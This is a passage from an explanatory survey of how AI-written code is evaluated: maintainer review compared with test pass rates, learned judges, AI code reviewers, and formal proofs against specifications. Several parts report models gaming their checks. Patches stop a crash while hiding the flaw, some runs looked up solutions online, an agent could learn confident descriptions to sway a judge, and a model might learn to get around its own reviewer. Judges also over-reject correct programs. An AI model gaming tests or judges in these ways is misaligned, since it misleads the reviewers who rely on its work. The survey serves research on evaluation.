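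Maintainers being fussy about finishing touches does not seem to explain most of the gap between their acceptance rate and the automated grader's pass rate. METR also asked how far each patch had progressed towards something the maintainer would merge, and counted a rating above 80% as a success. About 85% of the human patches reached 80% or more, but the models' success rate on this easier standard was still roughly half their pass rate with the automated grader. METR is less sure whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose about 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's pass rate, but the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level and shrank when METR included only the leading model of each period.

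For the main comparison, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. The sample was small and not random, so it cannot rule out the flaws that OpenAI reported among the hardest tasks.

### Why the maintainers said no

The reviewers gave a main reason for each rejection. "Core functionality" meant that the patch did not properly resolve the issue, and "breaks other code" meant that it damaged something elsewhere in the project. Both are failures of correctness that the tests had missed. "Code quality" covered verbose code and code that ignored the project's conventions, which are failures of acceptability. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections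 to basic functional errors.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers found more functional faults among its passing patches. With Claude 4 Opus, fewer attempts failed the tests and more failed only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

A much smaller, earlier study by METR found a similar split. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original authors' tests on 38% of attempts at 18 tasks. METR staff examined 15 of its patches and considered none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a functional fault. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring a passing patch up to standard.

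Quality problems can lead to errors when somebody has to change the code later. TechRadar's *What AI coding benchmarks still miss about software quality*, a column by a software company's chief executive, describes SlopCodeBench, an experiment in which agents repeatedly extended their own code as the requirements changed. In 89.8% of the runs, the code grew more repetitive, and in 80%, more of its complexity became concentrated in functions that were already too complex. The code can pass every test of its current behaviour while this happens.

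METR's March study has several limits. Each model had one attempt per task, with no chance to revise it after feedback, as human contributors usually can. The reviewers could not run the projects' automated checks, although METR told them the patches had passed a test-based grader. They might also have recognised some of the human patches. However, METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now several generations old.

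### Results with 2026 models

A Northwestern University study tested newer models on security faults, where accepting a bad patch can leave a system open to attack. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports that the researchers collected 112 of these faults from 84 projects, each with an input that crashed the program. Many benchmarks count a patch as successful if it stops the crash. The researchers also ran the tests that the maintainers had written for the real fix. The newest Claude model in the study stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61% of the time.

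For one fault in the programming language PHP, an AI-style patch made the program report an error whenever its inputs looked unusual. This stopped the crash but also blocked calls that PHP is supposed to handle. The patch and a proper fix both passed PHP's existing tests, and only the test written for the proper fix distinguished them. The researchers call a patch that hides a flaw "strictly worse than no fix at all", because people stop looking for the flaw. In one case, their stricter tests also wrongly failed an agent's correct fix, because a test file the agent had added clashed with the maintainers' file.

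Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, tried to measure acceptability directly. They work at Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Maintainers of 36 projects helped write 150 tasks and listed the faults, called blockers, that would stop them merging a patch. A patch with any blocker scores zero. Any other patch receives a score weighted across the maintainers' criteria. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all the tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

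One task was to add a function, `LOG_WARNING`, to print every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the other lines directly to the error output. The program prints the same text as it would if every line went through `LOG_WARNING`, so no test of its present output could detect the difference. But if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its output, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another. This was a blocker under the task's grading criteria.

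These scores have already risen. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6 on the 100-task set in October. That figure is not strictly comparable with the June result because it comes from version 1.1 of the benchmark, which, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, gives zero to runs that unfairly looked up solutions online. Epoch AI rates the benchmark "Not enough info".

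### Merged code can still be wrong

A maintainer's acceptance is also an imperfect label. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had previously merged. Maintainers can also accept patches they should have rejected. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches that coding agents had written to make programs faster. Nine produced no significant gain or slowed the program on its main workload. Nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests never reached. In 17 of 28 cases, the accompanying tests also passed on the unpatched code, so passing them was no evidence that the patch worked.

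*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged patches by coding agents and compared them with human patches in the same projects. The agents' patches had 1.62 times the odds of later needing a verified fix. When merged, the agent patches that later needed fixing looked almost the same as the others, so a more careful reviewer might not have caught them.

### Would better prompts and feedback close the gap?

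METR thinks that better prompts and more work on the agents could remove many of the quality faults, and it does not claim that the models were incapable of passing review. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, one of the study's authors, also expects even two- to tenfold gaps to close quickly because AI capabilities double every three to six months. The Northwestern study supports the point about prompts, since instructions on how to build and test the code raised the agent's success rate on C and C++ faults by 20 percentage points with no change to the model.

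Prompts can only include standards that somebody has written down, though. FrontierCode's prompts already include each project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style, and the best model in June still scored 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks. The guidelines for the `LOG_WARNING` task do not mention warnings that run over several lines, so a model has to infer that requirement from the function's purpose. Newer models may well do so more often.

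Feedback would probably help more, because a maintainer can point to the exact fault. But then the maintainer has spent time reviewing the patch and has made the judgment, and the model only has to act on it. A model that produces an acceptable patch after three rounds of comments has shown that it can repair code when told what is wrong, but not that it could have found the fault by itself. That ability matters most when no reviewer is available.

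Tests can give automatic feedback without a reviewer, but only on the faults they can detect. Developers are turning to learned judges for the rest. FrontierCode already uses a language model to grade qualities such as readability, so the reliability of its scores depends partly on that model's judgment.

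## Learned judges of program code

Unlike a test, a learned judge reads the program. Its input is text containing the task, the candidate program and an instruction, such as "Does the code meet the requirement?" Besides a verdict or a score, it may return a written critique that quotes lines and explains what is wrong with them. It can in principle flag the misuse of `LOG_WARNING`, which tests would miss. But it may give different verdicts on the same program.

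### How developers obtain a judge

There are four common kinds of judge:

- A *verifier* learns from test results. Developers run many programs against tests, add a final layer to a language model so that it outputs a single number, and train it to give higher numbers to the programs that passed.
- A *reward model* learns from human preferences. People compare several outputs for the same task, and the model learns to give higher scores to the ones they preferred.
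- A *prompted judge* is a general language model that receives written instructions for judging but no special training.
- In *self-checking*, the model that wrote a program gets it back and looks for mistakes.

Verifiers and reward models often learn from pairs. If $r(x, y^+)$ is the score for the better answer to task $x$ and $r(x, y^-)$ the score for the worse one, training usually adjusts the weights to reduce

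$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The training loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and falls to 0.05 when the better answer scores 3 points higher. AceCodeRM, one of the judges that Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested in *CodeJudgeBench*, learned in a similar way from 89,000 pairs of good and bad programs written by GPT-4o.

A learned judge picks up the errors in its training labels. A verifier trained on FFmpeg's test suite would learn to give high scores to incorrect patches that passed the suite. A reward model learns to favor what its raters liked, including code that only looked right to them.

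Developers use the scores in two main ways. In *best-of-n selection*, a model writes $n$ candidate programs and developers keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the score replaces a test result. Developers can send a written critique to a human reviewer, or back to the model so that it can revise the program.

### How much an acceptance is worth

Suppose a judge accepts 20% of incorrect programs and rejects 10% of correct ones. How much we can trust the programs it accepts depends on what share of the candidates were correct. The table shows the results for 1,000 candidates.

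| | 600 candidates right | 100 candidates right |
|---|---|---|
| Right programs accepted | 540 | 90 |
| Wrong programs accepted | 80 | 180 |
| Share of accepted programs that are right | 87% | 33% |
| Right programs rejected | 60 | 10 |
| Share of rejected programs that are right | 16% | 1.4% |

The judge is equally good in both columns. If $p$ is the share of candidates that are right, then among accepted programs

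$$\frac{\text{right}}{\text{wrong}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{0.9}{0.2} = 4.5 \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

An acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that a program is right by 4.5. This is enough for easy tasks, where most candidates are already right. On hard tasks, where people most need help, two thirds of the accepted programs may be wrong. For 99% of accepted programs to be right, the judge would have to accept no more than 1.4% of the wrong programs in the first column and 0.1% in the second.

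A second judge with the same error rates would multiply the odds by 4.5 again, raising the probability from 33% to 69%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. If it made the same mistakes, the probability would stay at 33%.

### Why the highest score can mislead

Best-of-n selection favours programs that the judge overrates as well as programs that are good. Even when the judge's errors are random, the winner's score is usually too high, and systematic errors can do more harm.

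Suppose half of a model's programs are right, and the judge scores nearly all the wrong ones below every right one. But one program in 1,000 is wrong and has some feature, perhaps a confident comment about edge cases, that makes the judge score it above everything else. A program picked at random is right 50% of the time. The top scorer out of 10 is right 98.9% of the time, because a set of 10 rarely contains an overrated program. The figure falls to 90.5% with 100 candidates and to 36.8% with 1,000, which is worse than picking at random. The judge's error rate stays the same, but a larger set is more likely to include an overrated program, which then gets the top score.

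Training a generator on the judge's scores can have the same effect, and it can also make the overrated feature common, because training favours whatever scores well. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) warn that a generator trained too hard to score well with a judge may produce overly cautious or stylised code that is harder to review. They present this as a risk rather than a measured result. For this reason, among others, OpenAI treats the judge it uses in training and the reviewer it ships to customers as separate problems. Over-sensitivity is tolerable in a training judge, which may also have extra information about the task. A shipped reviewer has to infer what the developer intended, and people stop using it if it raises too many false alarms.

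### Judges that reject correct programs

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured both kinds of mistake, rejecting correct programs and accepting faulty ones. They used more than 700 short programming tasks from three standard collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, with one correct and one faulty program for each task. Five models, the newest of which was Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, judged each program separately against the task description without running any code.

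Jin and Chen also varied the instructions. The simplest prompt asked only for a yes or no. The longest also asked the model, when it answered no, to explain what was wrong and fix it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet made these mistakes:

| | False rejects, yes/no only | False rejects, with explanation and fix | False accepts, yes/no only | False accepts, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
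| MBPP | 58.5% | 62.3% | 6.6% | 5.4% |
| QuixBugs | 40.0% | 50.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |

Asking for more reasoning made the model stricter but not more accurate overall. GPT-4o changed much more, and its false-reject rate on MBPP rose from 35.9% with the short prompt to 87.9% with the long one. Asking a model to find and fix a fault also suggests to it that there is one.

With the short prompt, Claude's acceptance of an MBPP program is good evidence that the program is right. If 60% of candidates are right, about 90% of those it accepts are right. But 48% of those it rejects are also right, so a rejection is only weak evidence that a program is wrong.

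Jin and Chen sorted the models' 4,190 explanations for false rejects into categories. Almost half (48.2%) described a supposed error in the program's logic, often without an input that would show it. Another 14.1% cited a requirement that was not in the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare. When Claude rejected a faulty program, its explanation nearly always described the symptom correctly but identified the type of bug in only 58–75% of cases, depending on the collection.

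Some of these false rejects may be defensible. Jin and Chen count a collection's reference solution as correct, but they acknowledge that a brief description can allow other behaviour, so a model that rejects the solution may have read the description in a different but reasonable way. The faulty programs were also small exercises, many with bugs inserted on purpose, so the low false-accept rates may not hold for the subtler mistakes that strong models make in large projects.

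Jin and Chen also tried running the code. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, their software ran both versions on the collection's own tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If both versions passed and behaved alike, or if only the original passed, the software overturned the rejection. Averaged over the five models, false rejects on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, while false accepts rose slightly for most models. But the collection's own tests largely define which programs count as correct, so the experiment gave the judge some of the information used to score it. The improvement would probably be smaller in a project with poor tests.

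### Judges that compare two programs

CodeJudgeBench gives the judge an easier task. The judge sees two answers to the same problem, one right and one wrong, and has to pick the right one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Jiang and colleagues built 5,352 such pairs from programming-contest problems, using tests to decide which answers were right. Strong models of early 2025 wrote the answers, so many of the errors are subtle. The pairs cover writing a program, repairing one, and predicting the correct output for a test.

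Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate of the 26 judges, averaging 82.1%. Models that reason at length before answering did much better than those that don't, and training models specifically to judge helped surprisingly little. Qwen3-8B, a small general model that reasons before answering, scored 65.6%. Self-Taught-70B, a judge trained by Meta and almost nine times as large, scored 56.4%, and the larger version of AceCodeRM scored 55.3%.

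Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 98.9% of the easy program-writing pairs correctly but only 62.2% of the hard ones. The study's design explains part of this gap, because Jiang and colleagues defined a pair as hard if few of the top judges got it right.

Swapping the order of the two answers also changed some judges' accuracy by as much as 14%. Scoring each program separately from 1 to 5 avoids this problem, but about half the pairs then tied. These ties are a concern for anyone using a judge outside such a test, because a developer with a single patch has no second program to compare it with and no guarantee that a correct program is among those being judged.

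Jiang and colleagues also had models write five answers to each problem, and counted a success only when the judge preferred a right answer to every wrong one. As a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 81.9% of the time on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 42.5% of the time on its own. A judge can appear reliable on single pairs and still be unreliable at picking the best of several candidates.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) used the same pairs to test whether irrelevant information would change the verdict. They did not change the programs, but added a short note about each one to the prompt. For example, the notes could describe the first program as a refined revision and the second as the original draft. They tested two small open models and an OpenAI model that they identify only as GPT.

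Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, one of the small models, was right on 61.0% of program-writing pairs when the correct answer came first and 44.3% when it came second. When the researchers added a note saying that the first answer had a confident, constructive tone and the second a hesitant one, accuracy rose to 92.6% when the first answer was correct and fell to 8.4% when the second was. With the note, the model chose the first program about 92% of the time, whether or not it was correct.

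GPT was a much better judge, but notes affected it too. When a note called the correct repair a refined revision, GPT's accuracy on repairs rose from 82.9% to 92.5%. On test outputs, a note crediting the correct answer to a well-known model lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 62.5%. To save money, Zhao and colleagues tested GPT only with the favourable note on the correct answer, so the higher scores show that the note influenced the verdict, not that GPT judged better.

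A coding agent usually writes the description that accompanies its patch. If a confident description raises the judge's score, an agent trained on that score could learn to write confident descriptions, whatever the quality of its code.

### From CriticGPT to reviewers that run code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's CriticGPT, an early learned judge that wrote critiques. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. OpenAI asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. The contractors then rated several critiques of each altered program, and a reward model learned to predict their ratings. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

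CriticGPT also used best-of-n selection. It generated 28 critiques of each program and selected the one with the highest reward-model score plus a bonus for each passage criticised. A larger bonus led to longer critiques, which caught more real bugs but contained more invented ones.

The inserted bugs gave the raters a known fault to look for. Without one, they agreed less about which critique was better, and critics trained only on unaltered programs performed much worse.

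Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on programs with naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. But CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial points much more often than people did. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone.

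Researchers at the time were less optimistic about models correcting their own answers. McAleese and colleagues write that in early work, self-correction succeeded more clearly when the model received extra information during the correction. A failed test or an error message provides such information, but rereading the answer does not.

CriticGPT reviewed short programs and could not search a whole project. Trębacz and colleagues write that its methods were unsuitable for practical use and that OpenAI's later reviewer can search the whole repository and run code. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 only the changed lines, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With the repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved it further.

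By October 2025, this reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Within the company, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. OpenAI reported the 52.7% figure about its own product, and it is only a rough measure of usefulness, since an author may act on a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one.

OpenAI deliberately accepted that the reviewer would miss more bugs in order to reduce false alarms. Its rule is that a comment is worth making if

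$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}} > 0$$

where each $C$ is a cost. Suppose that catching a bug saves an hour of work, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. Then the reviewer should speak up when it is at least 21% sure. If the bug could injure someone and catching it is worth 100 hours, the threshold falls to 0.25%. A reviewer tuned for everyday software will therefore stay silent about many suspicions that a team writing safety-critical code would want to hear. That team would also have to keep reading the comments when nearly all of them turned out to be wrong.

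### How many real defects reviewers find

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI reviewers could have caught real bugs before they entered a project. They started with the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. For each one, they used the project's history to trace the lines changed by the fix back to an earlier pull request, which they gave to the reviewer. They used a model to filter out bugs that a reviewer could not have inferred from the code, and dropped any they could not trace to exactly one pull request, which left 174 bugs.

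The two best of the nine review systems, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, each found about a third of the known defects. They did better on the most severe defects, finding 45.8% and 48.8% respectively. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of the known defects, although the graders considered 78.0% of its comments useful. A team that judged the product by whether its comments made sense would have overestimated its ability to catch bugs.

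All four underlying models found more defects when they criticised and revised their own reviews. For GPT-5-mini the gain was 6.9 to 12.6 percentage points, depending on which model graded the reviews. For GPT-5.2 it was 2.9 to 5.7 points and not statistically significant. These results are better than early research on self-correction would suggest, although the models were revising reviews of other people's code rather than code they had written.

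Finding a third of the defects is a better result than it sounds. The projects had merged all these pull requests, so human reviewers had presumably missed the same bugs. A project's history also shows who last changed a line, which is not always who introduced the bug, so some of the pull requests may not contain the defect. But these are well-known bugs in public projects, and a model may have seen the fixes during training.

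*SWE-PRBench* (2026) tested eight models on a sample of 100 pull requests, and none found more than 31% of the problems that human reviewers had pointed out. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) followed defects over several rounds of review, as discussion and revisions changed the code, and most of the models it tested missed a large share of them. People and models therefore overlook different things, so using both should catch more than either alone. This fits Pereira and colleagues' advice that AI reviewers should assist human reviewers and not decide alone what gets merged.

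These detection rates come from GPT-5.2 and models of similar or lesser ability, and stronger models have appeared since. *PROBE* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on audits of whole repositories. According to its full title, frontier coding agents find different bugs than maintainers fix. If so, a benchmark that contains only bugs maintainers fixed will underrate a reviewer that finds others.

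Researchers increasingly use learned judges to evaluate other learned judges. In CR-Bench-v2, language models decide whether a review comment identifies the known defect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the majority of three human experts on 71.7% of the 60 reviews they checked, while pairs of experts agreed with each other 48% to 75% of the time. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tests the Claude 5.5 models on 90 plausible but wrong patches. Language models applied the labelling rules to the patches, and each of the three authors checked 30. In one part of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 classified the reviews and no person checked their classifications, though both models belong to the family being tested.

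### When checking is easier than writing

Kalai and colleagues' argument suggests that checking should be easier for models than generating. In programming, this claim is most convincing when a judge can prove its objection by running the code, as with the leap-year function and the year 2100. One failing input is enough to show that a program is wrong, whereas writing a correct program may require a long search through possible designs. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer caught a large share of known serious problems with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. Their test set contained only problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it cannot show how many undiscovered problems the reviewer would miss.

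The advantage applies mainly to rejecting programs. When a judge rejects a program and supplies a failing input, anyone can run that input and compare the result with the specification, so the rejection requires little trust in the judge. To accept a program, the judge has to be confident that no input makes it fail, and a search that finds no failing input may have missed one. Trust in an acceptance therefore depends entirely on how well the judge searched.

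Checking is also harder when the judge shares the code author's misconception. Jiang and colleagues prompt the judge to solve the problem itself before comparing the two candidates. A judge that treats every fourth year as a leap year would write that one-line rule as its own answer, then prefer the candidate that matches it. It would also have no reason to test 2100, which is not a leap year.

Shared blind spots are a particular concern when the same model writes and reviews code. OpenAI's code generator and reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks. The reviewer found a smaller share of the known problems in the generator's code than in code written by people, and its performance on the generator's code also fell faster when it had less computation. Authors acted on 46% of its comments on pull requests written entirely by the generator, compared with 53% on those written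 by people. These gaps could come from shared blind spots or from differences in the kinds of mistakes that people and models make. OpenAI regards the reviewer as similarly effective on both, but acknowledges that it has no clean way to measure whether the model is learning to get around its own checks.

CodeJudgeBench points towards the second explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct program in 90.5% of pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 69.9% of pairs it had written itself. Most of that drop probably comes from Gemini's pairs being harder, rather than from a blind spot for its own mistakes, because Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy also fell, from 87.4% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pairs to 72.3% on Gemini's. A pair exists only when the model that wrote it solved the problem on some attempts and failed on others, and for a stronger model those are harder problems. As models get better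 at writing code, their remaining mistakes may become harder for every judge to find.

Using a different model as the judge may remove some shared misconceptions, but it does not supply missing information. A judge that sees only the changed lines cannot detect that another part of the program depends on the old behaviour. OpenAI found that access to the repository helps with this. Such access does not help when the relevant fact is a decision the maintainers never wrote down or a limit of the machine the software controls. The judge may then invent a requirement, as the models in Jin and Chen's study often did, or accept a program that anyone on the project would recognise as wrong.

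## Formal proof and the problem of writing the specification

When a learned judge accepts a program, its verdict is only as reliable as its search for failing inputs. A *formal proof*, by contrast, is a machine-checked demonstration that a program meets a formal specification for every input the specification permits. A language model may write both the program and the proof, and nobody has to trust the model, because a small checker examines every step of the proof. But the proof shows only that the program meets the specification, and the specification can be wrong.

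### What a proof checker does

The checker takes a specification, a program and a proof. The specification usually has a *precondition* $P$, which describes the inputs that the program must handle, and a *postcondition* $Q$, which describes how the output must relate to the input. For a program $f$, the proof is a series of steps that ends in the statement

$$\text{for every } x: \quad P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, f(x))$$

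The checker compares each step of a proof with a fixed set of logical rules. It accepts the proof if every step follows from earlier ones and otherwise reports a failure.

For the leap-year function, the postcondition is that the output is true exactly when the year is divisible by 400, or by 4 but not by 100. The one-line version cannot be proved to meet this postcondition, because it gives the wrong output for 2100. A proof for the correct version can deal separately with years divisible by 400, other century years, other years divisible by 4, and all remaining years.

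Proofs about programs with loops need an *invariant*, a statement that holds before the loop starts and still holds after each pass. If a loop searches a list for its largest number, the invariant is that the program has stored the largest number read so far. Once the loop has read the whole list, the stored number is the largest in the list.

Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle check a complete proof. Verifiers such as Dafny, Verus (for Rust) and Nagini (for Python) take invariants from the user and pass the remaining logic to an automatic solver. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Lean's designer, de Moura, prefers a checking core of a few thousand lines, which people can audit completely and others can rewrite independently as a cross-check.

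A proof checker should almost never accept a program that violates its specification. The main exception arises from commands that make the tool accept a statement without proof, such as Lean's `sorry`, and careful users ban them. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a successful proof is reliable evidence but a failed one is ambiguous, because the program may be wrong, the specification may be wrong, or the prover may not have found a proof that exists.

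### A sorting function that returns an empty list

Suppose that the specification of a sorting function says only that the output is in order:

$$\text{out}_i \leq \text{out}_j \quad \text{whenever } i < j$$

A function that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list contains no two items in the wrong order. The proof is trivial, and the checker correctly accepts it.

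People do write incomplete specifications. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay about how precisely programmers should state what they want from AI-written code, recommends tests that check a general property on thousands of random inputs. Its test for a sorting function checks only that no item is larger than the next one, so a function that always returns an empty list would pass.

Requiring the output to have the same length as the input isn't enough, because the function could turn [3, 1, 3] into [0, 0, 0]. Also requiring it to contain the same values is still too weak, because [1, 1, 3] would pass. The specification has to require the output to be a *permutation* of the input, meaning that every value appears equally often in both. The only sorted output that meets this requirement is [1, 3, 3].

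This specification fully determines the result for a list of numbers, but not for a hospital's list of patients sorted by urgency. It allows two equally urgent patients to appear in either order, while the hospital may expect whoever has waited longer to come first. Someone who knows how the hospital works has to notice the omission.

### Proofs that establish very little

Calling a program "verified" can therefore mean very different things. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a published method in which a model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a tool translates it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each of the 164 short problems in HumanEval, and Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, or 99.1%.

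They then checked whether the accepted programs had a postcondition that named a predicate or function from the accompanying specification. Only 1.9% did. Another 3.4% had a postcondition without such a reference, and 94.7% had no postcondition. For that last group, Dafny had proved things such as that the program was well formed and would eventually stop, but nothing general about whether its answers were right.

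The instructions explain much of this result. The worked example in the prompt had no postcondition and listed expected answers as runtime checks, which Dafny's verifier assumes will succeed. The 1.9% therefore describes one way of using the verifier and does not measure how well Opus 4.7 can write postconditions. Vempaty and colleagues also warn that a missing reference doesn't make a proof empty, since a postcondition can state the requirement directly.

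But the 99.1% does not measure correctness. Only 1,270 of the 1,640 programs passed a stricter set of tests, so at least 355 of the accepted programs, or 22%, failed it.

Vempaty and colleagues' system rejects any proof that doesn't refer to the specification, but 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) still failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on another. Some of these failures may come from errors in translation or in the tests, but weak specifications can also cause them. In one example, a function should return the largest number in a list, and its postcondition uses a predicate named `MaxCorrect`. The predicate requires only that the result is not negative, so a function that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] passes.

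### Formal specifications for 500 real issues

HumanEval problems are small and self-contained. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides formal specifications for all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, where a fix has to fit into a large existing project.

An AI agent drafted each specification with access to the issue, the faulty code, the human fix and the hidden tests. It also translated the faulty and repaired code into the verifier's language. Verifying every function that the repaired code calls would have been impractical, so for each unchanged function the agent wrote an *axiom*, a statement about the function's behaviour that the proof may assume. The researchers' software then ran each real function on many inputs to look for violations of its axiom.

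The repaired code had to verify against the specification, while the faulty code and most versions of the repaired code with a small deliberate error had to fail. Other models then searched for incorrect programs that would verify and correct programs that wouldn't.

In one issue, the plotting library matplotlib was cutting off part of a histogram. The formal specification requires the bounding box to contain every point and each of its four sides to touch at least one point. Without the second requirement, a box so large that the histogram looked tiny inside it would also satisfy the specification.

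Ma and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, which passed the hidden tests on 425 of 500 issues (85.0%) when given no specification. A model then tried to write new tests that the human fix passed and Opus's patch failed, and it succeeded for 134 of those 425 patches (31.5%). Ma and colleagues report this as 26.8%, which is the share of all 500 issues. Some of the 134 patches may be acceptable, because the issue may not specify what should happen on the input where the patch and the human fix differ.

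When Opus received the correct formal specification, its pass rate on the hidden tests rose to an average of 95.1% across three verification languages. Telling it only which functions and files to change raised the rate to 88.2%, so the rest of the specification added about 7 percentage points.

Some of that gain probably came from extra information. OpenAI's audit showed that some of the hidden tests check things the issue leaves out, and the agent that wrote the specifications had seen those tests. Ma and colleagues screened the specifications for hints about the fix, but a precise statement of the required behaviour still settles questions that a vague issue leaves open. A structured specification in ordinary English raised the pass rate further, to 97.8%.

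The formal versions did better under stricter scoring. On average, 94.2% of attempts passed the tests, were verified against the formal specification and matched the submitted patch. With the English specification, 80.0% both passed the tests and showed no difference from the human fix in the search. The two groups faced different checks, however. Ma and colleagues consider proof the stricter check, but the search may catch differences on points that a formal specification leaves open.

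### When the model writes its own specification

The benefit disappeared when Opus had to write the formal specification itself. Its pass rates in the three languages were 85.6%, 85.0% and 83.8%, about the same as with no specification.

Ma and colleagues also tested specification writing separately, giving the model only the issue and the project. A panel of AI auditors passed 56% of the specifications. The most common fault was a lack of *faithfulness*, meaning that the specification did not cover all the behaviour the issue required. On average, 42.5% of the specifications had this fault. A repair may involve several functions, and a specification that correctly describes only one of them will not catch errors in the others.

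In the audit, 92.3% of the specifications that accompanied failed patches were judged inadequate, compared with 50.5% of those that accompanied successful ones. So even when Opus had written a patch that passed the tests, its own specification was inadequate about half the time. A proof based on such a specification would have covered only part of the task or required the wrong behaviour. These verdicts come from language models, so they carry the uncertainty of any learned judge.

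Some requirements are hard to express as a relation between inputs and outputs. Ma and colleagues extended the method to SWE-bench Pro and succeeded on 242 of its 266 Python tasks. In 22 of the remaining 24, the patch changed nothing that a precondition or postcondition could detect. Most of those patches only renamed or moved code. The misuse of `LOG_WARNING` is similarly hard to specify, because a postcondition about the printed text would hold for both the good and the bad version.

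### Why proofs are easier to improve than specifications

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the three parts separately on 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust, with one attempt per model. For the proof task, the model received a correct program and a correct specification and had to add only the proof.

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
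| Program | 97.5% | 95.4% | 94.1% |
| Specification | 57.2% | 27.2% | 22.6% |
| Proof | 13.8% | 12.5% | 12.9% |
| All three together | 6.8% | 3.6% | 3.7% |

Proof was the hardest part for these models, whereas in SWE-Proof the main obstacle was the specification. Differences between the tasks help explain this. SWE-bench Verified fixes average 14 lines, while contest problems use intricate algorithms, and the median VeriContest proof is 94 lines for a 33-line program. Opus 4.8 could also run the verifier while it worked.

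Feedback from a verifier greatly helps models write proofs. On a sample of 200 VeriContest problems, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 14.5% of proofs after one round of repair and 48.5% after ten, with its failed proof and the verifier's error messages shown to it in each round. The gains were shrinking by the tenth round, and stronger models have appeared since. A model can keep trying until the verifier accepts a proof, and the accepted proof is as good as one a person wrote.

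No comparable checker exists for specifications, because they have to be compared with what somebody wanted. Xie and colleagues had people review every specification and still found 60 incomplete postconditions by testing them against wrong answers. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for each if the number is absent. The original postcondition accepted the wrong answer [−9, −8]. Finding such gaps took a median of 2,610 wrong answers per problem, and generating them required a program already known to be correct, which a developer asking a model for new code does not have.

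### Cheap proof and the choice of specification

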